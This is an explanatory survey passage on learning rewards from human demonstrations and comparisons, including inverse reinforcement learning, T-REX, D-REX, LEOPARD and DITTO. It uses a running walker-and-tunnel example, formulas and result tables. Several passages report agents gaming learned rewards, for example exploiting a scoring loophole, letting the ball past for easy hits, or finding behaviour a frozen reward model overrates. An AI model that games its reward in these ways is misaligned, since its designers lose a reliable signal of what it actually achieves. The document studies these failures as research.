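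These are worst-case results, and a single problematic pair of reward functions is enough to prove them. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible reward functions might exclude such pairs, provided the set still includes the true reward function.

### How large is the error usually?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also give a worst-case example in which a tiny difference between the real and assumed demonstrator leads to a very large error in the inferred reward. But the example changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, and they consider this unlikely in practice.

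They then assume that each observed action supports one best estimate of the reward, with support falling away steadily on both sides. Under this assumption, called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most

(2 / c) × D.

Here c measures how sharply the support falls away, and D is the KL divergence between the real and assumed behaviour, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. A better model of the demonstrator therefore lowers the limit on the error.

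Hong and colleagues' experiments agreed with this. In small gridworlds, simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip, and the reward error was small whenever the difference in behaviour was small. The researchers also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander* and trained a policy to imitate them. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily as they moved its model of the player from near-perfect towards this imitation.

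Each of these tests had only one unknown reward parameter. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. A reward of 0.01 for using a tunnel is very close to a reward of −0.01, but the two lead to opposite choices.

For someone with a false picture of the world, Hong and colleagues prove that

D ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions and Δ is the largest gap between the real and believed outcome probabilities. Like Rane and colleagues' limit on lost value, this one says little about people who have missed an option completely. Δ is 2 whether a demonstrator has missed one portal or all 20. With the grid's five actions, a largest reward R_max of 1 and a discount rate γ of 0.95, the limit on D is then 8,000. D itself may still be small if the demonstrator rarely passes the entrance, but a learner can't calculate it without knowing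 what the demonstrator would have done there with the right map in mind.

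## Atari games and robot arms: demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

If a demonstrator missed an option, a learner can show it to them and ask what they would have done had they known about it. Several systems since 2018 have combined demonstrations with comparisons, usually in that order. Their designers mostly wanted to save people's time or make up for clumsy demonstrations, but comparisons also help with options the demonstrator never considered. In a comparison, the person picks from the trajectories they are shown, so the learner knows the choice set, which can include a trajectory the person had never thought of.

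### Showing the walker the tunnel

Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods. If the pieces of feedback c₁, …, cₙ are independent of each other for a given reward function, then

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Π exp(βᵢ r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ r(ψᵢ(c))).

Each piece has its own rationality coefficient βᵢ, its own grounding function ψᵢ and its own choice set Cᵢ, over which the sum runs.

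Suppose the learner has seen the hurried walker take the scenic path once. It now shows the walker the path and the tunnel and asks which is better, and the walker picks the tunnel. With β = 1, this answer has a likelihood of 20.09 / 22.81 = 0.881 under Speed and 1.00 / 8.39 = 0.119 under Scenery. The effect on the learner's belief in Scenery depends on how it interpreted the walk:

| Feedback so far | Learner assumes the walker knew the tunnel | Learner is unsure | Learner knows the walker had not heard of it |
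|---|---|---|---|
| One walk on the path | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| One answer in favour of the tunnel | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| A second such answer | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Comparisons can therefore outweigh the false claim that the walker rejected the tunnel, but they don't remove it. The product still includes the term for the walk, which has the tunnel in its denominator. Each walk multiplies the odds of Scenery by 5.8, and each answer divides them by 7.4. After a week of daily walks, the learner in the first column therefore needs seven answers before it favours Speed.

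The unsure learner, which starts with a 50% belief that the walker knows about the tunnel, does better because the answer also changes how it interprets the walk. The answer raises its belief that the walker hadn't heard of the tunnel from 65% to 80%. None of the systems below can make this correction, because they have no variable for what the demonstrator knew.

### Nine Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained software agents to play nine video games without access to the score. An expert game tester first played each game between three and nine times, and the agent learned to imitate this play. The agent then played on its own while an annotator watched pairs of 1.7-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict these choices, using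 the two-option Boltzmann formula. The agent trained to maximize the predicted reward while the annotator kept judging new pairs, up to 6,800 in total. In most runs, the annotator was a program that picked whichever clip earned more points.

After the imitation stage, the demonstrations stayed in the agent's training data permanently, with a rule that each demonstrated action should be worth more than any of the 17 other actions by a fixed margin. This rule covers every alternative, whether or not the player considered it. In some runs, the software also generated automatic labels, each of which ranked a clip from the demonstrations above a clip from the agent's early play. Each label covers much less than the rule, since it concerns only one thing the agent actually did.

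These are average scores from runs with 6,800 simulated comparisons:

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

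Demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that starts from random play rarely scores, so the annotator mostly compares clips in which nothing of interest happens. This limits what comparisons can teach the learner about options the demonstrator never considered, because people can only compare behaviour the learner has already produced. Adding demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Annotators judge about 750 pairs an hour, so the full set takes about nine hours.

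In Enduro, a racing game, demonstrations made the agent worse. The expert played it relatively badly, and the trained agents beat the expert in every condition.

Breakout is closer to the walker's case. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball gets behind it. The demonstrations never show this, and Ibarz and colleagues say this is why automatic labels lowered the score. The evidence is limited because each condition had only three runs, and the scores depended heavily on whether the agent happened to discover the tunnel. An expert game tester may also have known the trick and not used it.

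A reviewer for the conference NeurIPS (2018) raised the general problem that poor demonstrations stay in the agent's training data and keep teaching it worse behaviour, even when the comparisons favour something better. Ibarz and colleagues tried gradually phasing out the margin rule, which improved results in Enduro but worsened them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A designer would therefore have to know in which games the demonstrator had missed something.

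### What an annotator can see in 1.7 seconds

Runs with human annotators did about as well as runs with simulated ones in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The human annotators gave the wrong answer for 5% to 10% of pairs, which was enough to seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

The annotators also rewarded things that the score didn't. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes earned reward by letting the ball past to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the score doesn't penalize, and the agent became passive.

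The length of the clips probably matters too, because showing people an option they hadn't considered doesn't help much if they can't see where it leads. Someone who watches 1.7 seconds of digging at the wall in Breakout sees a brick or two break, as in many other clips. The benefit of the tunnel comes later, when the ball gets behind the wall.

Comparisons did help with one kind of option that nobody had considered, behaviour that the reward model rated highly but that earned few points. When Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent found such behaviour, and its scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye were far below those from the normal procedure. No demonstration contained this behaviour, and no annotator had judged it. When comparisons continued during training, the annotator could mark it down once it became common.

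### One demonstration and fifteen questions

Demonstrating is harder with a robot arm than with a game controller. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced DemPref, which uses demonstrations to set the learner's starting belief and then refines it with comparisons the learner chooses.

In simulations, Palan and colleagues measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. After one demonstration and 10 comparisons, a learner did as well as one with no demonstration did after 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in *Lunar Lander* and 20 in a reaching task with a robot arm. In the reaching task, the learner learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, although it still did better than with none. The researchers explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce in this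 task, and that several poor ones make the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

Their formula may have contributed to this. The printed update for a demonstration with features Φ is

belief in w ∝ exp(β w·Φ) × prior belief in w,

where w is the list of reward weights. This is only the numerator of the Boltzmann formula. The denominator, which also depends on w, is missing. As a result, an option the demonstrator never considered can't distort the starting belief, but the learner also can't tell a choice from a necessity. If every route to work passes the post office, this learner concludes that the walker likes passing post offices, and more confidently with each walk. In the full formula, the post office would appear in every term and cancel.

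Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each used two systems: ordinary IRL with five demonstrations, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. When they watched the trained arm in a new layout, they judged that DemPref did the task better (p = 0.02). The IRL arm often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases, IRL had given too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, which was closer to the robot in one of the new layouts than it had been in training.

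Many participants struggled to steer the arm, and the study shows that comparisons can make up for such clumsy demonstrations. It doesn't test options the demonstrator never considered, because the participants knew what they wanted the arm to do. They didn't find DemPref easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and one participant found the comparison questions "tricky to understand".

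A variant called Iterated Correction is more relevant to unconsidered options. It includes the demonstration in the next question as a third option beside two new trajectories, and whichever of the three the person ranks highest takes that third place in the following question. The person can then compare what they did with options they may never have considered. The hurried walker would see the scenic path next to the tunnel as soon as the learner proposed the tunnel. In simulation, the variant helped more when the first demonstration was poor. In the driving task, ten questions with Iterated Correction were about as useful as 20 without it when the demonstration was good, and far more useful than 25 without it when the demonstration was poor. The user study didn't include this variant.

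### A question the learner stops asking

DemPref originally chose the questions whose answers were expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) found that this criterion is flawed because it gives one of its highest ratings to a question that shows the person two identical trajectories. The learner can't predict the answer, but only because the person has no reason to choose either option. A more realistic example is a question about whether someone would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

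Their alternative measures a question's value by its information gain:

value = (learner's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's expected uncertainty about the answer).

A question with identical options now has a value of zero. In studies with 15 people using simulations and 12 using a real arm, participants found the new questions easier. The method can also offer an "about equal" answer, and it stops when no remaining question is worth the time and effort.

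Bıyık and colleagues also give a proof that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but a learner that already has one can choose better questions. The proof holds for one question, but for several it also assumes that choosing the best next question each time leads to the best sequence, which isn't guaranteed. In simulations, starting with demonstrations was consistently better, but only slightly.

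However, this calculation uses the learner's own model to measure information, and that model is wrong when the demonstrator never considered an option. Before any walks, asking the hurried walker to compare the path and the tunnel is worth 0.47 bits. If the learner counts the tunnel as rejected with β = 1, it values the question at 0.25 bits after one walk on the path and at 0.01 bits after three, because by then it assigns 99.5% probability to Scenery. A learner that asks only questions worth more than 0.05 bits would then never ask this one, the only question that would correct it.

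Bıyık and colleagues reduce this danger by giving demonstrations a β of 0.02 in most of their experiments, while comparisons effectively have a β of 1. If the learner uses 0.02 in the full formula, three walks raise its belief in Scenery only to 0.52, and the question keeps nearly all its value.

### Demonstrations early and comparisons later

A learner can choose the order as it goes, by calculating which type of feedback should be most informative and asking for that. Jeon and colleagues tested this in eight gridworlds, four for learning and four for testing. In each of ten rounds, the learner asked for either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever it expected to leave the smallest set of possible reward functions. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations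 alone, and reached it in fewer rounds than comparisons alone.

This result depends on a strong assumption. The simulated human was perfectly optimal, and the learner treated each demonstration as proof that no other trajectory in its set was better. If such a learner observed the hurried walker, it would eliminate Speed after the first walk and Scenery after the answer about the tunnel, leaving it with no hypotheses.

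Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern under the same kind of assumption in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. With five pieces of feedback, all of one type, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function the most, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons did. Even unlimited demonstrations show only what someone would do, whereas comparisons can also show how that person ranks two routes they would never take.

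Demonstrations lose their early advantage when people are unreliable. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people with the same β for every type of feedback. A demonstration was the most informative query when β was high, but a comparison was the most informative when β was low. Someone with a low β chooses almost at random, and from a huge set of options they will usually pick one that reveals little about their aims. A well-designed comparison leaves out such options. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that always starting with demonstrations isn't good enough.

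A robot could also let people decide which type of feedback to give. Jeon and colleagues suggest treating this decision as another choice that reveals something about the reward. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have corrected its movement instead. But the designer then also has to guess which types of feedback the person was choosing between, and someone who doesn't know that the robot accepts corrections hasn't decided against giving one.

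### How much weight a demonstration should get

All of these calculations depend on β. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating it does much more harm than underestimating it. Part of the explanation is a simple limit. If the best available option is better than the person's choice by some shortfall, then

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β × shortfall).

The hurried walker's shortfall is 2, so the likelihood of the walk under Speed is at most 0.14 when β is 1 and 0.0025 when β is 3. These limits apply even if the walker never considered the better option.

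They therefore recommend guessing low when β is uncertain. They also try to prove that, if the person is optimal, the true reward function always fits best, whatever β the learner uses. But the proof leaves out the denominator, and the claim is false in general. If someone prefers the path over the main road by one unit and always takes it, a reward function with a gap of two units makes that choice more likely than the true one does, at every positive β. Their simulations still support the recommendation, because low guesses did little damage in them.

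It is better to measure β separately for each type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues give people a known reward function to pursue, record their feedback and choose the β that makes this feedback most likely. In simulations, 20 pieces of feedback of each type were enough for the learner to do almost as well as one given the true β.

They also tested the method on seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered comparisons nearly perfectly. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations and made no difference for comparisons. Fitting helped most when the learner could choose which type to ask for, because the fitted values led it to avoid demonstrations. The study was very small, and people outside an experiment may not be able to adopt someone else's aims on request.

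Lowering β on demonstrations is a crude way to handle unconsidered options, because it also weakens the evidence from options the person did reject. In the earlier lava example, at β = 0.1, the rejected route raises the learner's belief that the demonstrator dislikes lava only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the unconsidered route lowers it only to 0.48.

This is acceptable if comparisons can replace the information the learner loses. If the learner uses a β of 0.1 for the hurried walker's demonstration and 1 for comparisons, its belief in Scenery is 0.53 after the walk and falls to 0.13 after one answer in favour of the tunnel. A learner that knew exactly which options the walker had considered would have a belief of 0.12.

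But a β measured in one place may be wrong in another. If the known task takes place in a town where the walker knows every route, the fitted β will be high. At β = 5, the learner would then assign Scenery a probability above 99.99% after a single walk in the town with the unknown tunnel. If the known task takes place in the town with the tunnel, the walker does worse than random, so a learner that doesn't allow negative values sets β to zero and ignores the walks.

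The simulations of biased people show a similar problem. Fitting β helped with short-sighted demonstrators but not with optimistic ones, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. For them, the best β varied more from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on known tasks didn't carry over well. Of the biases in the study, optimism is the closest to having false beliefs about the world.

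### Using a demonstration inside the comparisons

Some recent methods turn a demonstration into a comparison instead of treating it as a choice from every possible trajectory. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) assume that the demonstrated behaviour is better than random behaviour. In their simulations, this worked better than comparing demonstrations with other imperfect attempts at the task. The assumption is also much safer, since even a demonstrator who has missed the best option usually does better than random movement. However, the learner gets less information from it. The hurried walker's path beats aimless wandering whether they want speed or scenery, so the comparison barely helps to show which they want. LEOPARD, from *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* by Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), also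 trains one reward model on both demonstrations and preferences, and DITTO applies a related idea to language models.

Demonstrations can also help a learner interpret comparisons. When someone prefers one clip to another, their choice doesn't show which moments made the difference. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use a single demonstration to estimate which moments mattered. Their method measures how far each step in a clip is from the most similar step in the demonstration, and gives closer steps more weight in the clip's total reward. In simulated robot tasks such as closing a box or opening a drawer, it had the highest success rate of six methods on six of eight tasks, with either 100 or 200 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, it closed the box in 47% of attempts, compared with 17% for the next best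 method. The test was somewhat uneven because the other five methods used no demonstration.

This weighting brings back part of the problem that comparisons were supposed to solve. Suppose the hurried walker demonstrates the path and then says the tunnel is better. The steps through the tunnel are least like the demonstration, so they get the least weight. The reward model will tend to credit the streets that both routes share and learn little about the tunnel.

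## LEOPARD: demonstrations ranked above the learner's own attempts

A learner can also compare demonstrations with each other. Suppose the hurried walker takes the scenic path one day and a canal route the next, and says the first walk was better. The learner now has evidence about what makes a route good, without having to assume that either route was the best available.

### Learning from a ranking of poor demonstrations

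Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. They argued that ordinary IRL rarely does much better than the demonstrator because it looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. T-REX looks for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and training adjusts the network so that higher-ranked demonstrations get higher total rewards. For each pair of demonstrations, T-REX uses the two-option Boltzmann formula, so the denominator contains only demonstrated trajectories. The top demonstration doesn't have to be good, and the reward function can rate some other trajectory higher.

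In the walker's case, the canal route is as scenic as the path but as slow as the main road. Someone who loves scenery would be indifferent between the two, while someone in a hurry would prefer the path. With β = 1, ranking the path above the canal raises the learner's belief in Speed from 0.50 to 0.59. Averaged over the two reward functions, the tunnel then scores 1.78 and the path 1.41, so the learner recommends the tunnel, which the walker has never heard of.

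T-REX gets enough training data from a few demonstrations by comparing thousands of short excerpts from them. In most of the Atari games, the excerpt from the better demonstration never starts earlier than the one from the worse demonstration, which encourages rewards that grow as a game progresses.

Brown, Goo and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained software agents. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. When the demonstrations came from human novices, it beat the best one in three of five games.

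The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. When workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ranked the software agents' games, their judgements matched the true scores for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. In simulated robot tasks, ranking the demonstrations by when they occurred in the demonstrator's training usually worked about as well as ranking them by score.

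### Making a ranking out of noise

Often nobody has ranked the demonstrations. D-REX, from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* by Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), creates its own ranking. It trains a copy of the demonstrator, then makes the copy worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. It ranks the resulting trajectories from least to most noisy and learns a reward function from the ranking, as T-REX does. The method works only if the demonstrator is better than random and performance gets worse as the noise increases.

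D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The table gives the best of three training runs for each method, which slightly overstates performance because choosing the best run requires knowing the true score.

| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
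| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

In Q*bert, T-REX's agent found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic no demonstration had shown. But T-REX's learned reward predicted the true scores poorly, so the agent may have succeeded more by luck than by good inference. D-REX's agent used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX's reward function came to favour long games that neither side won clearly.

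D-REX tends to give a low reward to anything that becomes more common as noise increases, including options the demonstrator never considered. A copy of the hurried walker never enters the tunnel, but random turns sometimes lead into it, so the tunnel appears mostly in low-ranked trajectories. In the three-route example, random choice earns this walker 1.33 on average instead of 1, so the ranking is reversed. The assumption that more noise makes behavior worse is safer in a long game, where random button presses rarely lead to a better strategy.

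### When a learner is sure to do better

Brown, Goo and Niekum also give a condition that guarantees the learner will beat the demonstrator's average. They treat the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The true reward may differ from it by up to e in any state. The learner does better than the demonstrator if

demonstrator's shortfall > F + 2e / (1 − γ).

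The shortfall is how far the demonstrator's average falls below the best possible result. F is the largest gap, over all features, between the learner's discounted total and the optimal policy's. With a discount rate γ of 0.95 and an error e of 0.01, the last term is 0.4, so the guarantee covers only demonstrators whose shortfall exceeds 0.4.

The condition has limited use because it assumes that the learner already has a nearly correct reward function and behaves nearly optimally, which nobody can check without knowing the true reward. It also doesn't involve rankings. According to a separate result, rankings help because a random comparison halves the range of possible reward weights on average, so about seven comparisons remove 99% of it. Real comparisons aren't random, though, and many repeat the same information.

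Kim and colleagues, who proved that ranking methods can keep a large error, also point out that these methods don't apply when demonstrators are equally good at different things. For example, the 20 walkers who each know one shortcut can't be ranked.

A recent alternative, *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), uses the demonstrators' identities instead of a ranking. It treats each person's data as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal actions, in proportions that differ from person to person. The method trains a classifier to predict who produced each action, then uses the predictions to work out which actions are probably optimal. In simulated control tasks, this worked about as well as training on the optimal actions alone, even when those made up only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data. However, the method can only identify optimal actions that appear in the data,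 so it would miss a tunnel that no demonstrator uses.

### What LEOPARD claims about a demonstration

T-REX compares demonstrations only with each other, so it doesn't use the fact that a decent demonstration is also better than most other behaviour. Brown, Ek and Mullins (Jason Brown, not the Daniel Brown of T-REX) use part of this information in LEOPARD. They assume that a good demonstration is better than every trajectory the learning agent has produced, rather than every possible trajectory.

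LEOPARD uses only trajectories it already has, for practical reasons. When the reward function is a neural network, nobody can add up the rewards of all possible behaviour, and in many environments it is hard even to generate realistic examples of it.

It expresses all feedback as partial orderings. A partial ordering states that some trajectories are better than others and may leave other pairs unranked. LEOPARD treats each trajectory in an ordering as a Boltzmann-rational choice from a set containing itself and everything ranked below it:

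P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / (exp(β R(τ)) + Σ exp(β R(τ′))).

The sum runs over every trajectory τ′ that the ordering places below τ. The likelihood of all the feedback is the product of these probabilities over every trajectory and every ordering. A trajectory with nothing below it has a probability of one, so its term doesn't change the product.

LEOPARD treats each comparison between two excerpts of behaviour as a separate ordering with two members, so contradictory answers don't break the method. The demonstrations share one large ordering, in which good demonstrations rank above everything the agent has done. Any negative demonstrations, which are examples of what not to do, rank below all of it. If someone has ranked the good or negative demonstrations among themselves, the ordering includes those rankings too.

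Suppose the hurried walker demonstrates the path as a good route and the canal as a bad one, and the agent has so far tried only the main road. LEOPARD then treats the path as chosen from all three routes, and the road as chosen from the road and the canal. With β = 1, the likelihood of both choices is 0.576 × 0.5 = 0.288 under Speed and 0.422 × 0.269 = 0.114 under Scenery, which raises belief in Speed from 0.50 to 0.72.

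Part of this increase is unjustified. The canal is no slower than the main road, so for this walker the negative demonstration isn't worse than the agent's attempt. Brown, Ek and Mullins met the same problem in Cliff Walking, a test environment where the agent can easily do as badly as the negative demonstrations, so they used two orderings there. One placed good demonstrations above the agent's attempts, and the other placed them above the negative demonstrations. The same change lowers belief in Speed to 0.59 in the walker's case, but a designer has to know about the problem to make it.

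With this formula, the training loss is the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty for sudden changes in reward. If the loss falls below ln 2, the reward function is consistent with every ranking it was given. Simpler formulas that pool all the demonstrations lack this guarantee. Suppose behaviour C is better than B, B is better than A, and a person demonstrates B and C. A pooled formula can fit well by giving C a very high reward while rating B below A. An agent that starts with A and has to pass through B to discover C may then never leave A.

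The agent first acts at random, and training then runs for eight rounds. In each round, a simulated person compares excerpts of the agent's behaviour, and the newest trajectories join a pool of all the earlier ones. The reward model then trains on the comparisons, the demonstrations and the pool until its loss stops changing much. The agent trains on the resulting reward function and produces more trajectories. Demonstrations therefore influence the reward model throughout training, unlike in a two-stage pipeline that trains on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards.

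### Four simulated environments

Brown, Ek and Mullins tested LEOPARD on two simulated running robots (Half Cheetah and Ant), Lunar Lander, and Cliff Walking, a small grid with a cliff. They ran each condition with 16 random seeds. All the feedback was synthetic. A program compared excerpts using the true reward with some noise, and the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward or, for negative demonstrations, on its opposite.

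The experiments compared LEOPARD with two other methods that use both demonstrations and comparisons. One was a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL followed by training on comparisons. The other came from *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*, which adds comparisons to a method that trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour apart from the demonstrator's. The table shows the average true reward at the end of training, using the best setting of each rival method in each environment.

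| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations and comparisons | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD, good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
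| Adversarial imitation, good demonstrations and comparisons | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| IRL, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

With the same kinds of feedback, LEOPARD beat both other methods by a wide margin on every task. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the margin comes from the weaker claim about demonstrations. LEOPARD also used rankings among the demonstrations, which the other methods couldn't. The researchers set the amount of feedback at what LEOPARD needed to do moderately well, and they implemented only part of the adversarial method. With good demonstrations alone, IRL scored 849 on Cliff Walking and LEOPARD scored 580, although the difference is within the noise.

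No mixture of feedback was best in every environment. Good demonstrations alone did best on Lunar Lander and Ant, and good demonstrations plus comparisons did best on Half Cheetah. Brown, Ek and Mullins write that all three types of feedback together did best on Cliff Walking, but their table shows 883 for good and bad demonstrations without comparisons and 514 for all three. Except on Lunar Lander, the top two mixtures are too close to tell apart with 16 runs.

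Replacing good demonstrations with bad ones lowered the score considerably on Half Cheetah and Ant. The total amount of feedback stayed roughly fixed, so the drop may have come from having fewer good demonstrations rather than from any harm done by the bad ones.

### When the agent finds the tunnel

LEOPARD's claim has a clear advantage over the usual one because each ranking concerns two trajectories that exist, so a designer can show both to a person and ask whether the ranking is right. Until the agent tries the tunnel, LEOPARD also infers nothing from the walker never using it. If the agent has tried only the main road, the walker's demonstration leaves the learner's beliefs at 50:50.

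But the claim also covers everything the agent does later. Once the agent goes through the tunnel, that trip joins the pool and is ranked below the walker's demonstration. Belief in Scenery rises to 0.85, the same error that a learner with the full map makes at the start. If the pool contains ten tunnel trips and one trip along the road, the formula gives 0.97. The software trains on random samples from the pool, so in practice the share of tunnel trips matters more than their number. The reward model then steers the agent away from the tunnel. The ranking was correct only until the agent found something better than the demonstration.

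Earlier methods have the same problem. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows that many popular IRL methods amount to ranking the expert above the learner, and it combines this ranking with people's preferences. It also proves that when the only rankings place the expert above the learner, the learner's true reward will be close to the expert's if training goes well. This keeps the learner from doing much worse than the expert, but also from doing much better.

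Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe what can go wrong even when the learner only catches up. A classifier that has to separate the demonstrations from the agent's attempts works well while the attempts are failures. Once the agent succeeds, the classifier may resort to irrelevant differences, such as the lighting in an image. Xu and Denil instead treat the attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of them are successes, then

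(1 − η) × error on failures = error on all attempts − η × error on successes.

The demonstrations supply the last term, so the classifier can learn what failures look like without anyone labelling them. In simulated robot tasks, this did much better than an improved version of the adversarial method. But the correction assumes that successes look like the demonstrations. A trip through the tunnel doesn't look like a walk along the path, so the classifier would probably still count it as a failure.

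LEOPARD's tests provide little evidence about this problem. Its demonstrators had learned from the true reward by trial and error, and the researchers picked the best of them. Nobody hid an option from them, as Kim and colleagues did with the portals. One result suggests that a false ranking doesn't always prevent the agent from outperforming its demonstrators. In Half Cheetah, the demonstrators' plotted scores appear to stay at around 3,000 or below, yet LEOPARD's agent reached 5,020 from demonstrations alone. This is probably because the better demonstrations were also faster, so the ranking among them favoured running even faster. The hurried walker's demonstrations might not favour taking a tunnel in the same way.

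A designer could limit the damage by ranking demonstrations only above the agent's early attempts, as the automatic labels in the Atari experiments did. The designer could also include the demonstration in the comparisons, as Iterated Correction does, and drop the ranking if the agent's attempt is preferred. LEOPARD doesn't do this, because both excerpts in each of its comparisons come from the agent.

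## DITTO: a user's own writing ranked above every model draft

A year before LEOPARD, *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) used a very similar ranking to make a language model write like a particular person. Its method, DITTO, needs fewer than ten samples of that person's writing. It ranks each sample above anything the model writes in response to the same request, including drafts from later versions of the model.

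A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, so a complete reply is a trajectory. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹ different replies of just ten tokens. Someone writing an email considers only a handful of them. The tutorial lists this as a limitation of learning rewards from demonstrations, because the standard formula assumes that the person knew every available option.

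### Turning seven samples into 280 drafts

DITTO begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model to make the user's samples more probable. This stage stops early so that the model doesn't memorise them. The model then writes ten drafts for each prompt, trains on comparisons between drafts and samples, and writes ten more. With the published settings, seven samples lead to 280 drafts over four rounds without anyone having to judge them.

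Each batch of training data mixes comparisons in fixed proportions:

| Share of comparisons | Ranked higher | Ranked lower |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | The user's sample | A draft from the current model |
| 20% | The user's sample | A draft from an earlier version |
| 10% | A draft from a later version | A draft from an earlier version |

The last row assumes that the model improves in every round. Shaikh and colleagues can't guarantee this, but say it was usually true in practice. Results did get slightly worse in the second round. The comparisons in this row also matter least. In a test on ten authors, leaving them out lowered DITTO's win rate against other methods from 70.1% to 68.1%, while leaving out the 20% group lowered it to 63.6%. When all the drafts came from the start of training, the win rate fell to 57.3%.

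The first two rows rest on the paper's definition of the user as an expert whose writing earns the highest possible expected reward, so no version of the model can do better on average. A particular draft may still be better than a particular sample, as an appendix notes. But the definition excludes anyone who regularly misses a better way to write something. It also conflicts with the paper's claim, which adapts the condition from D-REX, that DITTO can outperform the demonstrator, because no model can outperform a writer who already earns the maximum expected reward.

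### A reward hidden in the model's probabilities

DITTO trains on these comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of a reply y by how much training has changed its probability:

r(y) = α log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + constant.

Here π(y) is the probability of the reply under the model in training, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the model as it was just after SFT. The constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when the two-option Boltzmann formula compares them. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, the loss is

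−log σ(α log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − α log(π(l) / π_ref(l))),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

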